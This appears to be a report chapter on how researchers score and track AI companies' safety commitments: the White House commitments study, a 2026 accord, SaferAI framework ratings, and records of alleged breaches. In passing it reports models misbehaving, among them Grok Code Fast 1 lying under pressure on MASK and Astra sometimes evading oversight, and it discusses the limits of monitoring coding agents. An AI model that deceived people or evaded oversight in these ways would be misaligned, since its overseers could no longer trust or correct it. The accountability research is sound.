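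The scorers were often strict, as their published reasons show. Salesforce had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises, in which staff attack a system to find its faults, but scored 0 because the scorers found no evidence that the exercises covered the risks named in the commitment. Amazon described its red-teaming but not the results, so it did not receive the point for reporting. Anthropic described tools for managing access but did not specifically state that it restricted access to model weights, so it scored 0 on that item.

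The researchers graded the vaguest promises leniently, giving credit for any constructive step even if the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The researchers question whether promises this vague mean anything.

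The reasons given for each score also let readers find scores to dispute, which a letter grade alone would not. The scorers denied Amazon the point for covering all the listed risks in its red-teaming because they found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. They gave Anthropic the point, but their stated reason mentions neither risk. In another cell they credit Anthropic with testing for autonomous replication, so the score may well be right.

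### What the study found

On average, companies earned 53.3% of the points. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. OpenAI led Anthropic by only one indicator (25 to 24), a gap too small to mean much given that the scorers initially disagreed on nearly a quarter of the cells.

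| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming by staff and outsiders | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
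| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The security of model weights was the weakest area, with an average score of 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results. Palantir's score accounts for the difference. The full table of scores gives the company all three points, while the introduction lists it among eleven companies with none. Changing its three points to zeros lowers the average from 22.9% to 16.7%. Weight security is the weakest area either way, but anyone who uses Palantir's score should check the reasons behind it. The overall average also varies slightly, and is 54% in the abstract of the peer-reviewed conference version by Wang and colleagues.

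Some silence about security is justified, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help an attacker. But each of the three points went to at least one company, so the others could probably publish more. The 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because companies need to publicise a reward scheme for it to work.

The 92% for marking AI-generated content is inflated because companies that made no models for sound or images, such as Anthropic, got all four points by default. About a third of Scale AI's points came from this rule. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Leaving out the four indicators would lower the overall average from 53.3% to 47.4%. Marking them "not applicable" for companies without such models and dividing by the number of remaining indicators would probably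 have been better.

Every indicator counts equally, so a commitment's weight depends on how many indicators the researchers split it into. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 points, while rewards for reporting flaws account for only two. The researchers also publish an average that weights all eight commitments equally, in which Microsoft overtakes Google, 74% to 72%. Neither weighting comes from the White House, which did not rank the commitments.

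The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. Membership itself earned points, because the researchers counted it as evidence that a company shared information with other companies and belonged to a body that shares information on risks. That could explain at most two points out of 30, or about 7 of the nearly 34 percentage points between the groups. The members are also mostly the largest developers, with more models to report on and more staff to write the reports. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing business better.

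For a culture researcher, the most relevant of the 30 indicators is probably the one about empowering trust and safety teams. Only two of the sixteen companies, Google and Inflection, earned the point for it. Google had built these teams' assessments into its process for launching models, and Inflection had authorised its team to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Because so few companies earned the point, the indicator is of little use for validating a survey, and the overall score hardly reflects it because it supplies only one point in 30.

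### How the two designs differ

Nine companies appear in both projects. Each project covers only the companies that signed the promises it tracks, so xAI is only in the Seoul tracker, Nvidia is only in the White House study, and DeepSeek, which signed neither set, is in neither. A company can therefore avoid a bad grade from a commitment tracker by no longer making commitments.

The study is easier to check than the tracker, because another team could take its rules, score the same documents and count the disagreements. Its weakness is that a company gets the same 1 whether it barely met the rule or went far beyond it. All sixteen companies got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. The tracker's grades depend much more on who gives them, but they can reflect the difference between a firm threshold and a vague one, and a good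 grader will notice an escape clause that a yes-or-no indicator wouldn't capture.

They also differ in whether they are meant to be updated. Wang and colleagues describe the companies as they were at the end of 2024, which won't become outdated as long as people remember the date. Johnston intended to keep updating his tracker as companies released and changed their policies. This is more useful to readers who want current information, but researchers have to save a copy because next month's grade may be based on a different document.

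A scorer could combine the designs by recording whether a company kept each part of a promise by its deadline and, for the parts it did, separately rating the quality of the result. This would keep a record that is close to fact apart from one that is openly a judgement. The tracker already takes a step in this direction by separately counting the companies that fell short.

### Testing the White House accord of 2026

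On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a new set of voluntary promises. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) give its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

The accord has four steps. The companies promised to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers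 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

A scorer could have done almost nothing with this in September because none of the steps had a date. In early December, the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them, and the last two columns below apply the method used for Seoul to them.

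| Deadline | Promise | An outsider can check | An outsider can't check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces a team and who leads it | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company or the auditor confirms the contract | What the auditor may see, and what it finds |
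| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the announcement appears on time and contains dates | Whether the company has the staff and budget to follow it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards | Whether employees follow them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check that the company is keeping its promises | Whether the company reports a meeting and who sits on the committee | Whether a company that held no meeting had aimed to |

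The roadmap is the easiest promise to score because it commits the company to announcing something. If nothing has appeared by 1 January, the company has missed the deadline. A scorer can also save the roadmap and check its dates later, so this promise could produce several more promises to score.

The promise to hire an auditor looks equally firm but covers much less than it suggests. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and wait years for a report without breaking its promise. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's board, so unless the company publishes them, outsiders will know that an audit took place but not what it found.

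The reported terms of this promise don't define "independent", so a fair test would have to. One reasonable rule would disqualify a firm that earns substantial fees from the company for other work. The scorer would also need an "unconfirmed" verdict alongside "kept" and "broken", because a company might hire an auditor on time without telling anyone, and a score of 0 would wrongly mark the promise as broken.

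The standards due in January are the hardest to judge. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the December meeting, notes that the "critical areas" the new controls must monitor are still not fully defined. A company could adopt a minimum standard for a narrow set of risks and truthfully say it had met the deadline. The word "aim" makes the promise about the board meeting practically impossible to break, much as "commercially practicable" did for Meta's promise.

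Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, tailored to each company, and publicly verifiable. The December deadlines make the accord more precise about time, but not about content. All six companies made the same promises, even though Nvidia mainly makes chips and OpenAI mainly develops models. Verification will depend mostly on what the companies choose to announce.

The part of the accord most relevant to safety culture has no deadline of its own. Duball reports that the internal controls should include giving the staff who oversee models enough power to stop the models from hacking into other systems. This closely resembles the 2023 promise to empower trust and safety teams. Five of the accord's six signatories were in the White House study, and only Google earned the point for that promise. A scorecard could reuse the study's rule with little change, requiring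 the company to name the team and publish evidence of its resources or authority, such as a written right to stop a deployment.

LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles in the same week that the companies set these dates. The Ditchley Foundation drafted the principles as a framework for "a human-centred approach" to AI.

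## SaferAI: rating the written frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the promises companies make in their written safety frameworks, while commitment trackers check whether companies keep their promises. SaferAI takes its standard from industries that have managed serious risks for decades, such as nuclear power and aviation, and scores each framework on how much of that standard it includes. Its founder, Siméon Campos, says this should work because these industries deal with very different objects but follow very similar principles for managing risk (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*).

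A company that followed those principles would first decide how much risk it was willing to impose on other people. It might accept less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. It would then choose a measurable sign that the risk is rising, usually a test of what a model can do, and set the result at which it must act. For each trigger, it would set a target for its safeguards, such as blocking more than 99% of attempts to trick the model into helping an attacker. If it couldn't meet the target, it would stop development until it could.

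Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found nothing close to this. OpenAI, for instance, counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept, so it scored 10% for combining severity with probability.

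The borrowed standard is difficult to apply to AI partly because nuclear and aviation engineers learned much of what they know from accidents, and their hazards change slowly. Stelling and colleagues cite this difference as a reason for AI companies to plan further ahead. The numbers are also harder to produce for AI. An airline can estimate failure rates from a long record of flights, but nobody has a comparable record for biological attacks planned with AI. The researchers describe their list as an aspirational benchmark and don't claim that any company could meet it today. All twelve companies scored zero on three of the 65 indicators.

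### How the scoring works

The indicators fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and step-by-step accounts of how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers the accepted level of risk, the triggers and the targets for safeguards.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and the monitoring that shows whether they still work.
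- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, audits, oversight by the board, culture and openness.

SaferAI weights the indicators within each dimension by how important it considers them, then multiplies the weights through several levels to get each indicator's share of the total score. Coverage of risks already known from the literature is worth 5% of the total, the policy on halting development 3.25%, and a culture in which staff can speak up 0.8%.

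Each indicator has a checklist, and a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each indicator. A score of 0% means that the company doesn't mention the subject, and 10% means that it barely acknowledges it. A score of 25% means some evidence of thought but few details, 50% a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% substantial detail with minor gaps. Scores of 90% and 100% are for excellent and exemplary treatment. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers thought that distinguishing silence from a bare mention needed more precision than distinguishing between two middling efforts.

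A company also scores lower for writing "we may consider" a measure than for writing "we will" take it, though wording is only one of several considerations. On the indicator for halting development, xAI said that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" and got 50%. Meta got the same score despite a clear commitment to stop, because the commitment applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a threat.

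One researcher scored the first three dimensions and a second scored governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency. Together they published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggested improvements, so a reader can dispute any score in detail. But unlike in the White House study, no second scorer independently scored the whole set, so there is no agreement rate to show how reliable the scores are.

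### Scoring one passage

One indicator concerns whether a company keeps checking that its safeguards work. The checklist's criteria are monitoring that is systematic and continuous, a reason to be confident that the company would notice a failing safeguard, and an analysis of how the monitoring itself could fail.

In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The passage mentions monitoring after release, which rules out 0% and probably 10%. But it doesn't describe what the monitoring covers or how often it happens, and it doesn't address the other two items. The words "may" and "if deemed necessary" also leave the company free to do nothing. A reasonable score for the passage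 alone is 25%.

The previous version of Google DeepMind's framework was better. In it, the company wrote that the safety case "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revised threat models, and named the evidence it would monitor, such as misuse attempts and the results of continued testing. That rates 50%, a structured approach with important gaps.

SaferAI also lowered the score when the wording changed, but gave the newer framework a more generous 50%. Its scorers read the whole document and may have found support elsewhere in it. The indicator is worth 2% of the total, so the disagreement amounts to half a point overall, or half the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta in the final table.

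### The scores

SaferAI revised the paper in spring 2026, and the table below shows the revised scores in per cent. The last column shows scores for the part of governance that covers the tone set by leaders, attention to risk in daily work, and whether staff can speak up.

| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Culture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
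| Anthropic | 34 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 63 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 20 |
| G42 | 24 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 47 |
| Meta | 21 | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 32 |
| Amazon | 18 | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 17 |
| xAI | 16 | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 58 |
| Nvidia | 16 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 37 |
| Magic | 11 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
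| Naver | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Composite of best practices | 54 | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 72 |

The composite, an imaginary company that copied the best framework on every indicator, would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Each practice behind that score already appears in some company's framework. This is evidence against the excuse that the standard is impossible to meet, though it doesn't prove that one company could carry out all the practices.

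The composite scores highest on governance, at 75%, where companies can copy risk committees and auditors from banks and nuclear operators. It scores lowest on analysis and evaluation, at 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies are failing to adopt known governance methods, while the methods needed for analysis and evaluation may not exist yet.

On 16 of the 65 indicators, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. This may mean that the leading developers have something to learn from the others, or that a company with less capable models can promise more because it doesn't expect to have to deliver soon. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't show which explanation is right.

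G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, came third overall and second on governance. The paper discloses that SaferAI contributed to writing G42's framework. The framework may simply be good, but a company has an obvious advantage in covering a rater's criteria if that rater helped write its framework.

SaferAI rates Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch ranked Google DeepMind far ahead. SaferAI credits Meta with more explicit accounts of how a model could cause harm and firmer commitments on monitoring after release. AI Lab Watch gave substantial weight to published safety research, an area where Google DeepMind is strong and that SaferAI leaves out.

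### How the scores moved

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, scored six companies from 0 to 5. Anthropic led with 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate". *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's explanation of the system, counts only grades above 4 as strong. Meta and Mistral AI were rated "very weak", and xAI got 0 because it had published almost nothing about managing risk, Campos told Chow.

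The second edition came out on 17 July 2025, and TIME's *Top AI Companies Have 'Unacceptable' Risk Management, Studies Say* (2025) covered it alongside a new edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. The first edition's scores in the table are converted to percentages. Google DeepMind's first-edition score is an estimate from Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which reports that it was twice Meta's.

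| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Revised paper, spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 44 | 35 | 34 |
| OpenAI | "weak" | 33 | 33 |
| Meta | 14 | 22 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | about 28 | 20 | 20 |
| xAI | 0 | 18 | 16 |

Anthropic fell partly because it changed its framework days before releasing its Claude 4 models, dropping a commitment to have defences against insider threats in place by then. TIME reported that Campos called this "very bad process". SaferAI also attributed some of the differences between the editions to its more detailed method.

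SaferAI had also changed its method in a way that probably hurt Google DeepMind more. In 2024 it gave credit for any public document, including system cards and research papers, but in 2025 it assessed only the frameworks. This change fits Campos's explanation for Google DeepMind's low score, which was that the company did some good safety research but made few solid commitments. He also called its release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure", but ratings based only on the frameworks could not take that into account.

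The published figures don't show how much of Anthropic's nine-point fall came from changes at Anthropic and how much from changes in SaferAI's method, so the October 2024 and July 2025 scores are not directly comparable. Later comparisons are more reliable because SaferAI intends to keep the method fixed. For example, xAI's drop from 18% to 16% followed a new framework in August 2025 that replaced several firm commitments with "may".

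The composite hardly changed between the December 2025 version of the paper (52%) and the revision (54%). beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes 53% from SaferAI's ratings site. The revision scores Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not version 3.0, so its scores are best read as describing late 2025, despite the revision's later date.

### Does the rating reward good drafting?

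The main objection to SaferAI's approach is that it rates documents, and a company can improve a document without changing anything else. xAI, for example, ranked eighth overall but second on culture, at 58%. It got 50% for the tone set by its leaders, based on statements such as its claim that it "seriously considers safety and security". It also got 50% for risk culture because it said it might survey its employees about future developments in AI, and 75% for promising to protect whistleblowers. Yet in July 2025 xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, although its draft framework committed it to sharing test results.

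The ratings can also understate how much safety work a company does. Google DeepMind told TIME that they didn't take all of its safety work into account, which is true by design. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) supports this objection, even though it is critical of the companies. Its reviewers found that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' behavior, and they called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

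SaferAI has good reasons to read only the frameworks. A research paper shows what a company did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended adversarial testing in 2022, but if its current framework doesn't include the practice, an outsider can't tell whether it continues. Large companies also publish far more than small ones, so counting everything would reward them for volume.

The argument for "will" over "may" is that a framework is supposed to settle what a company will do before a dangerous model exists and before the company can make money from releasing it. If the framework says only what the company "may" do, outsiders can't predict what it will do or judge afterwards whether it did the right thing. Firm wording also exposes the company to legal penalties, which SaferAI regards as part of the purpose. Under California's SB 53, a developer that violates its own framework can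 be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it's still unclear what counts as one.

This is a good defence of the ratings as a measure of how firmly and completely companies have committed themselves, but a much weaker one of the ratings as a measure of safety, as Stelling and colleagues largely concede. They accept that they may overrate a company that promises a lot but does little of it, and underrate one that doesn't write down its good practices. They also check only that a process is present, so a company can score well for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

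SB 53 has mixed effects on the ratings. Breaking a firm promise has more serious consequences than it did in 2024, so a company that makes one now gives better evidence that it intends to keep it. But the law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may" in a company's framework, even if the company's practices haven't changed.

### The alternative: asking experts whether a framework would work

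A grader could instead ask directly whether a framework would keep people safe and whether the company is likely to follow it. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a way to do this in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, when only four companies had published frameworks. Experts would grade each framework on seven qualities, guided by 21 more specific questions.

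| Quality | What the grader asks |
| --- | --- |
| Credibility | If the company followed the framework, would risks stay acceptable? |
| Robustness | Does the framework allow for uncertainty? |
| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
| Compliance | How likely is the company to comply? |
| Empowerment | Do the people who carry out the framework have the power to do so? |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
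| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? |

Grades run from A, the gold standard, to F. They depend on how fully the framework meets the description of a quality, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the effort matches the stakes. A C, for example, means the framework covers the core of the quality but the effort falls just short of what the stakes require.

The rubric differs most from SaferAI's checklist on credibility. Alaga and colleagues want graders to judge whether the threat models, thresholds and safeguards would work, even if they match the best current practice. They allow that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it's safe. A grader who thought a company's danger threshold was too high could lower its credibility grade, which SaferAI's scorers can't do.

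The compliance question directly answers the objection about drafting, but it is not enough without the other questions. Google DeepMind's sentence about updating its safety cases would score well on both feasibility and compliance, because a company can hardly fail to do something it only "may" do. The same sentence should score badly on credibility. The rubric keeps the seven grades separate, so a reader would see both results, which an average would hide.

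The drawback is that the rubric relies heavily on the grader. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of the qualities are hard to measure objectively, that few people could grade them credibly, and that graders may struggle to tell six grades apart. The rubric also contains no sample commitments for companies to follow, so a company with a D might not know what to change, while SaferAI gives every company specific suggestions. The paper illustrates the rubric with invented frameworks, not real ones.

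It suggests three ways to apply the rubric. External researchers could give their grades in a survey. They could also take part in a Delphi study, where they would complete the survey, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then revise their grades. Or a third party could carry out an audit with access to confidential information and key staff. Only the auditor could see whether a company was complying, so the researchers would have to predict compliance, mostly from how the company had treated its earlier promises.

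## Recording changed policies and alleged breaches

An event record is a list of dated entries, each comparing what a company promised with what it did. A complete entry includes the rule, the conduct, the allegation and the company's reply.

A record of events doesn't have to weight its entries, and a reader can check one entry without accepting the rest. But the number of entries can't be used to rank companies, since a company that makes few promises has few to break. Companies that publish more about their models also give critics more to find. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, complaining in February 2026 that it is a bad incentive to scrutinise companies that disclose risks while giving a free pass to those that do nothing.

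### Watchtower and two other records

Gallagher summarises several cases from the Midas Project's Watchtower and links to fuller analyses on the dashboard. The cases suggest that staff identify changes by comparing the old and new versions of a policy, and check for a possible breach by comparing the policy in force on a model's release date with what the company published about the model. If the documents lack the information they need, staff can ask the company, as they did twice with Google in February 2026.

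Anyone can repeat these comparisons if somebody has kept the right version. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four dated versions of its framework, from May 2024 to April 2026, so readers can tell that version 3.0 applied in February 2026. If a company replaced a file without keeping the old one online, outsiders would need to find a saved copy.

Stein-Perlman listed promises and lapses on separate pages of AI Lab Watch. When he announced the commitments page, he called it the best in the site's resources section and asked readers to tell him what was missing. A list of promises complements a list of breaches because it includes promises that a company has kept and those not yet tested. His page on integrity incidents has a broader scope than Watchtower, since a company can act dishonestly without changing its safety framework. He intended to keep the commitments page current,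 but only one of the cases below happened before he stopped maintaining the site.

*Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, takes a looser approach and pairs "What They Say" with "What They Do". One pair sets a statement that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art beside the company's claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". The comparison is fair because both concern whether Anthropic is advancing the state of the art.

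Other pairs are weaker. ControlAI contrasts Anthropic's support for testing and auditing regimes with its lobbying against those proposed in California, but a company can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill. It also lists Sam Altman's move from warning of "lights out for all of us" to worrying about effects on industry. Altman may have changed his mind or his public relations strategy, but he broke no promise. A researcher would have to separate broken promises from inconsistent statements before counting the entries in this collection.

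### Breaking a rule

Gallagher divides the Midas Project's cases into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. "Evading" implies bad faith, which is hard to prove from outside the company. It is safer to ask whether a company broke a rule, read it narrowly or rewrote it.

The clearest breach is xAI's. In August 2025, the company published a full safety framework to replace a draft that was mostly placeholders. The framework barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark.

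xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A test of lying in conversation may indeed be a poor guide to how a coding model behaves. But coding agents often work with little supervision, and Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of them is, if anything, greater. If xAI thought coding models deserved an exemption, it could have written one into the framework a week earlier.

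xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it falls below the limit only if it counts lies.) On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three points either way, so 49% is weak evidence that the model lies less than half the time. An event record would still have to list the release as within the limit.

OpenAI's missing risk tiers look like a breach by omission. In May 2026, the company published its Frontier Governance Framework, as SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign each model a tier from one to three in every category, and each tier would have its own safeguards.

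OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for all three contain no tiers and no sections corresponding to the four categories. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times.

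OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the new document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had publicly rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so in that area its reply is a reasonable answer to the charge of secrecy, though not to the charge of breaking the rule.

The answer is much weaker for loss of control. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that category, so no other rating can substitute for the missing tier. OpenAI did publish evidence that Astra could sometimes evade oversight. But under the company's own rules, the tier determines which safeguards it must apply, so the evidence alone doesn't settle which ones are required.

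### Reading a rule narrowly

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against misalignment (a model deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging their research). It said OpenAI hadn't put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI defended itself in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal use of such a model required the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said it had no evidence that this model was autonomous enough to require them.

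The two sides disagree mostly about whether the rule applied, and less about what OpenAI did. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it didn't block harmful actions as they happened. The company acknowledged in the card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment.

The critics have the better case on the wording. OpenAI accepts that a reader could take the framework to require the safeguards, and Calvin, Steven Adler (a former OpenAI researcher) and Zvi Mowshowitz (a writer) all found the text clear. OpenAI published its intended meaning in the same document that introduced the model, and the Midas Project argues that the company should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI's later account of what it meant is weak evidence because it spares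 the company a demanding requirement.

The evidence on autonomy is less clear. OpenAI had no robust test for it, so it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The system card also has evidence that supports the critics. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks even after tens of hours of analysis.

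OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model's cyber capability was High, but rated it High because it couldn't rule that out. It also lacked evidence of long-range autonomy, but in that case it concluded that the safeguards weren't required. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would probably have applied the safeguards.

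This reading is still disputed and no breach has been proven, which a short entry can easily fail to convey. Fortune changed the headline of Nolan's article the day it appeared to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and moved the company's denial higher in the story.

Whether Google broke its commitment depends on what counts as an important update. In its framework, Google promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports capability results, but critics couldn't find a system card.

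A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed that the launch was safe. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google corrected its initial statement, saying that the framework had not technically required anything new but that it had run extra tests and would share them.

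A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which would mean the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The timing supports the inference but doesn't prove it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* doesn't settle the matter either, since it refers readers to Gemini 3 Pro's card for known limitations and part of the evaluation approach.

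Comparing the scores is a little unfair to Google, because a mode that reasons for longer should beat the ordinary model even without an update. But Google's defence relied on tests of the ordinary model, and a gain of more than 50 points over that model is surely a material increase in performance. If Google did run the extra tests, it may have done what the rule required while denying that the rule applied. In the quoted passage, Google promised to evaluate the model but did not promise to publish the results.

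Two months later, Google issued version 3.1 of its framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, found that the framework now explains more clearly when and how the company reassesses new versions of a model.

### Rewriting a rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 removed the company's commitment to pause development. The change broke no promise, but it belongs in an event record. Anthropic's staff gave two main reasons for it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that because a finding of dangerous capability could force a ruinous slowdown, Anthropic was under "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked such capabilities. He does not believe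 the company made unreasonable calls as a result.

Karnofsky argues that if a test result can cost a company billions, its staff have a motive to design an easy test or interpret the result generously, so they might measure more honestly under a milder rule. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient.

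Stein-Perlman had suggested an alternative when he announced his commitments page. If a measure would be burdensome and ineffective for one company alone, the company could promise to adopt it once assured that every other frontier company would too, and explain what assurance it would accept. It could then no longer use competitors as an open-ended excuse, though somebody would have to organise the agreement.

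The Seoul commitments allow companies to rewrite their policies, but if a tracker left out these changes, a company could avoid every breach by weakening each rule shortly before it applied. Campos had complained about this kind of timing when Anthropic released Claude 4. A useful entry would therefore include the dates of both the change and the next major release. More such entries are likely. Google DeepMind, for example, expects its *Frontier Safety Framework* to "evolve substantially".

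### What a tracker can establish from outside

| Case | Type | What public documents establish | What would need inside access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | Broke a rule | A score above the company's own limit | Who approved the release, and whether anyone objected |
| OpenAI, missing risk tiers | Apparently broke a rule | No tiers in three system cards | Whether staff assigned tiers privately and applied the matching safeguards |
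| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Read a rule narrowly | The High rating, and OpenAI's description of its wording and monitoring | How staff understood the rule before the release |
| Google, Deep Think | Read a rule narrowly | The promise and the rise in performance | Which model Deep Think used, and what the extra tests found |
| Anthropic, policy 3.0 | Rewrote a rule | The removal of the promise to pause | How far commercial pressure affected earlier decisions |

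Policy changes are the easiest to establish, because comparing two versions of the document is enough. A breach is nearly as easy to establish when the rule contains a number or requires the company to publish something. For example, Fortune reports that OpenAI promised to publish its risk assessments, so recording risk tiers in a private file would not fulfil that promise.

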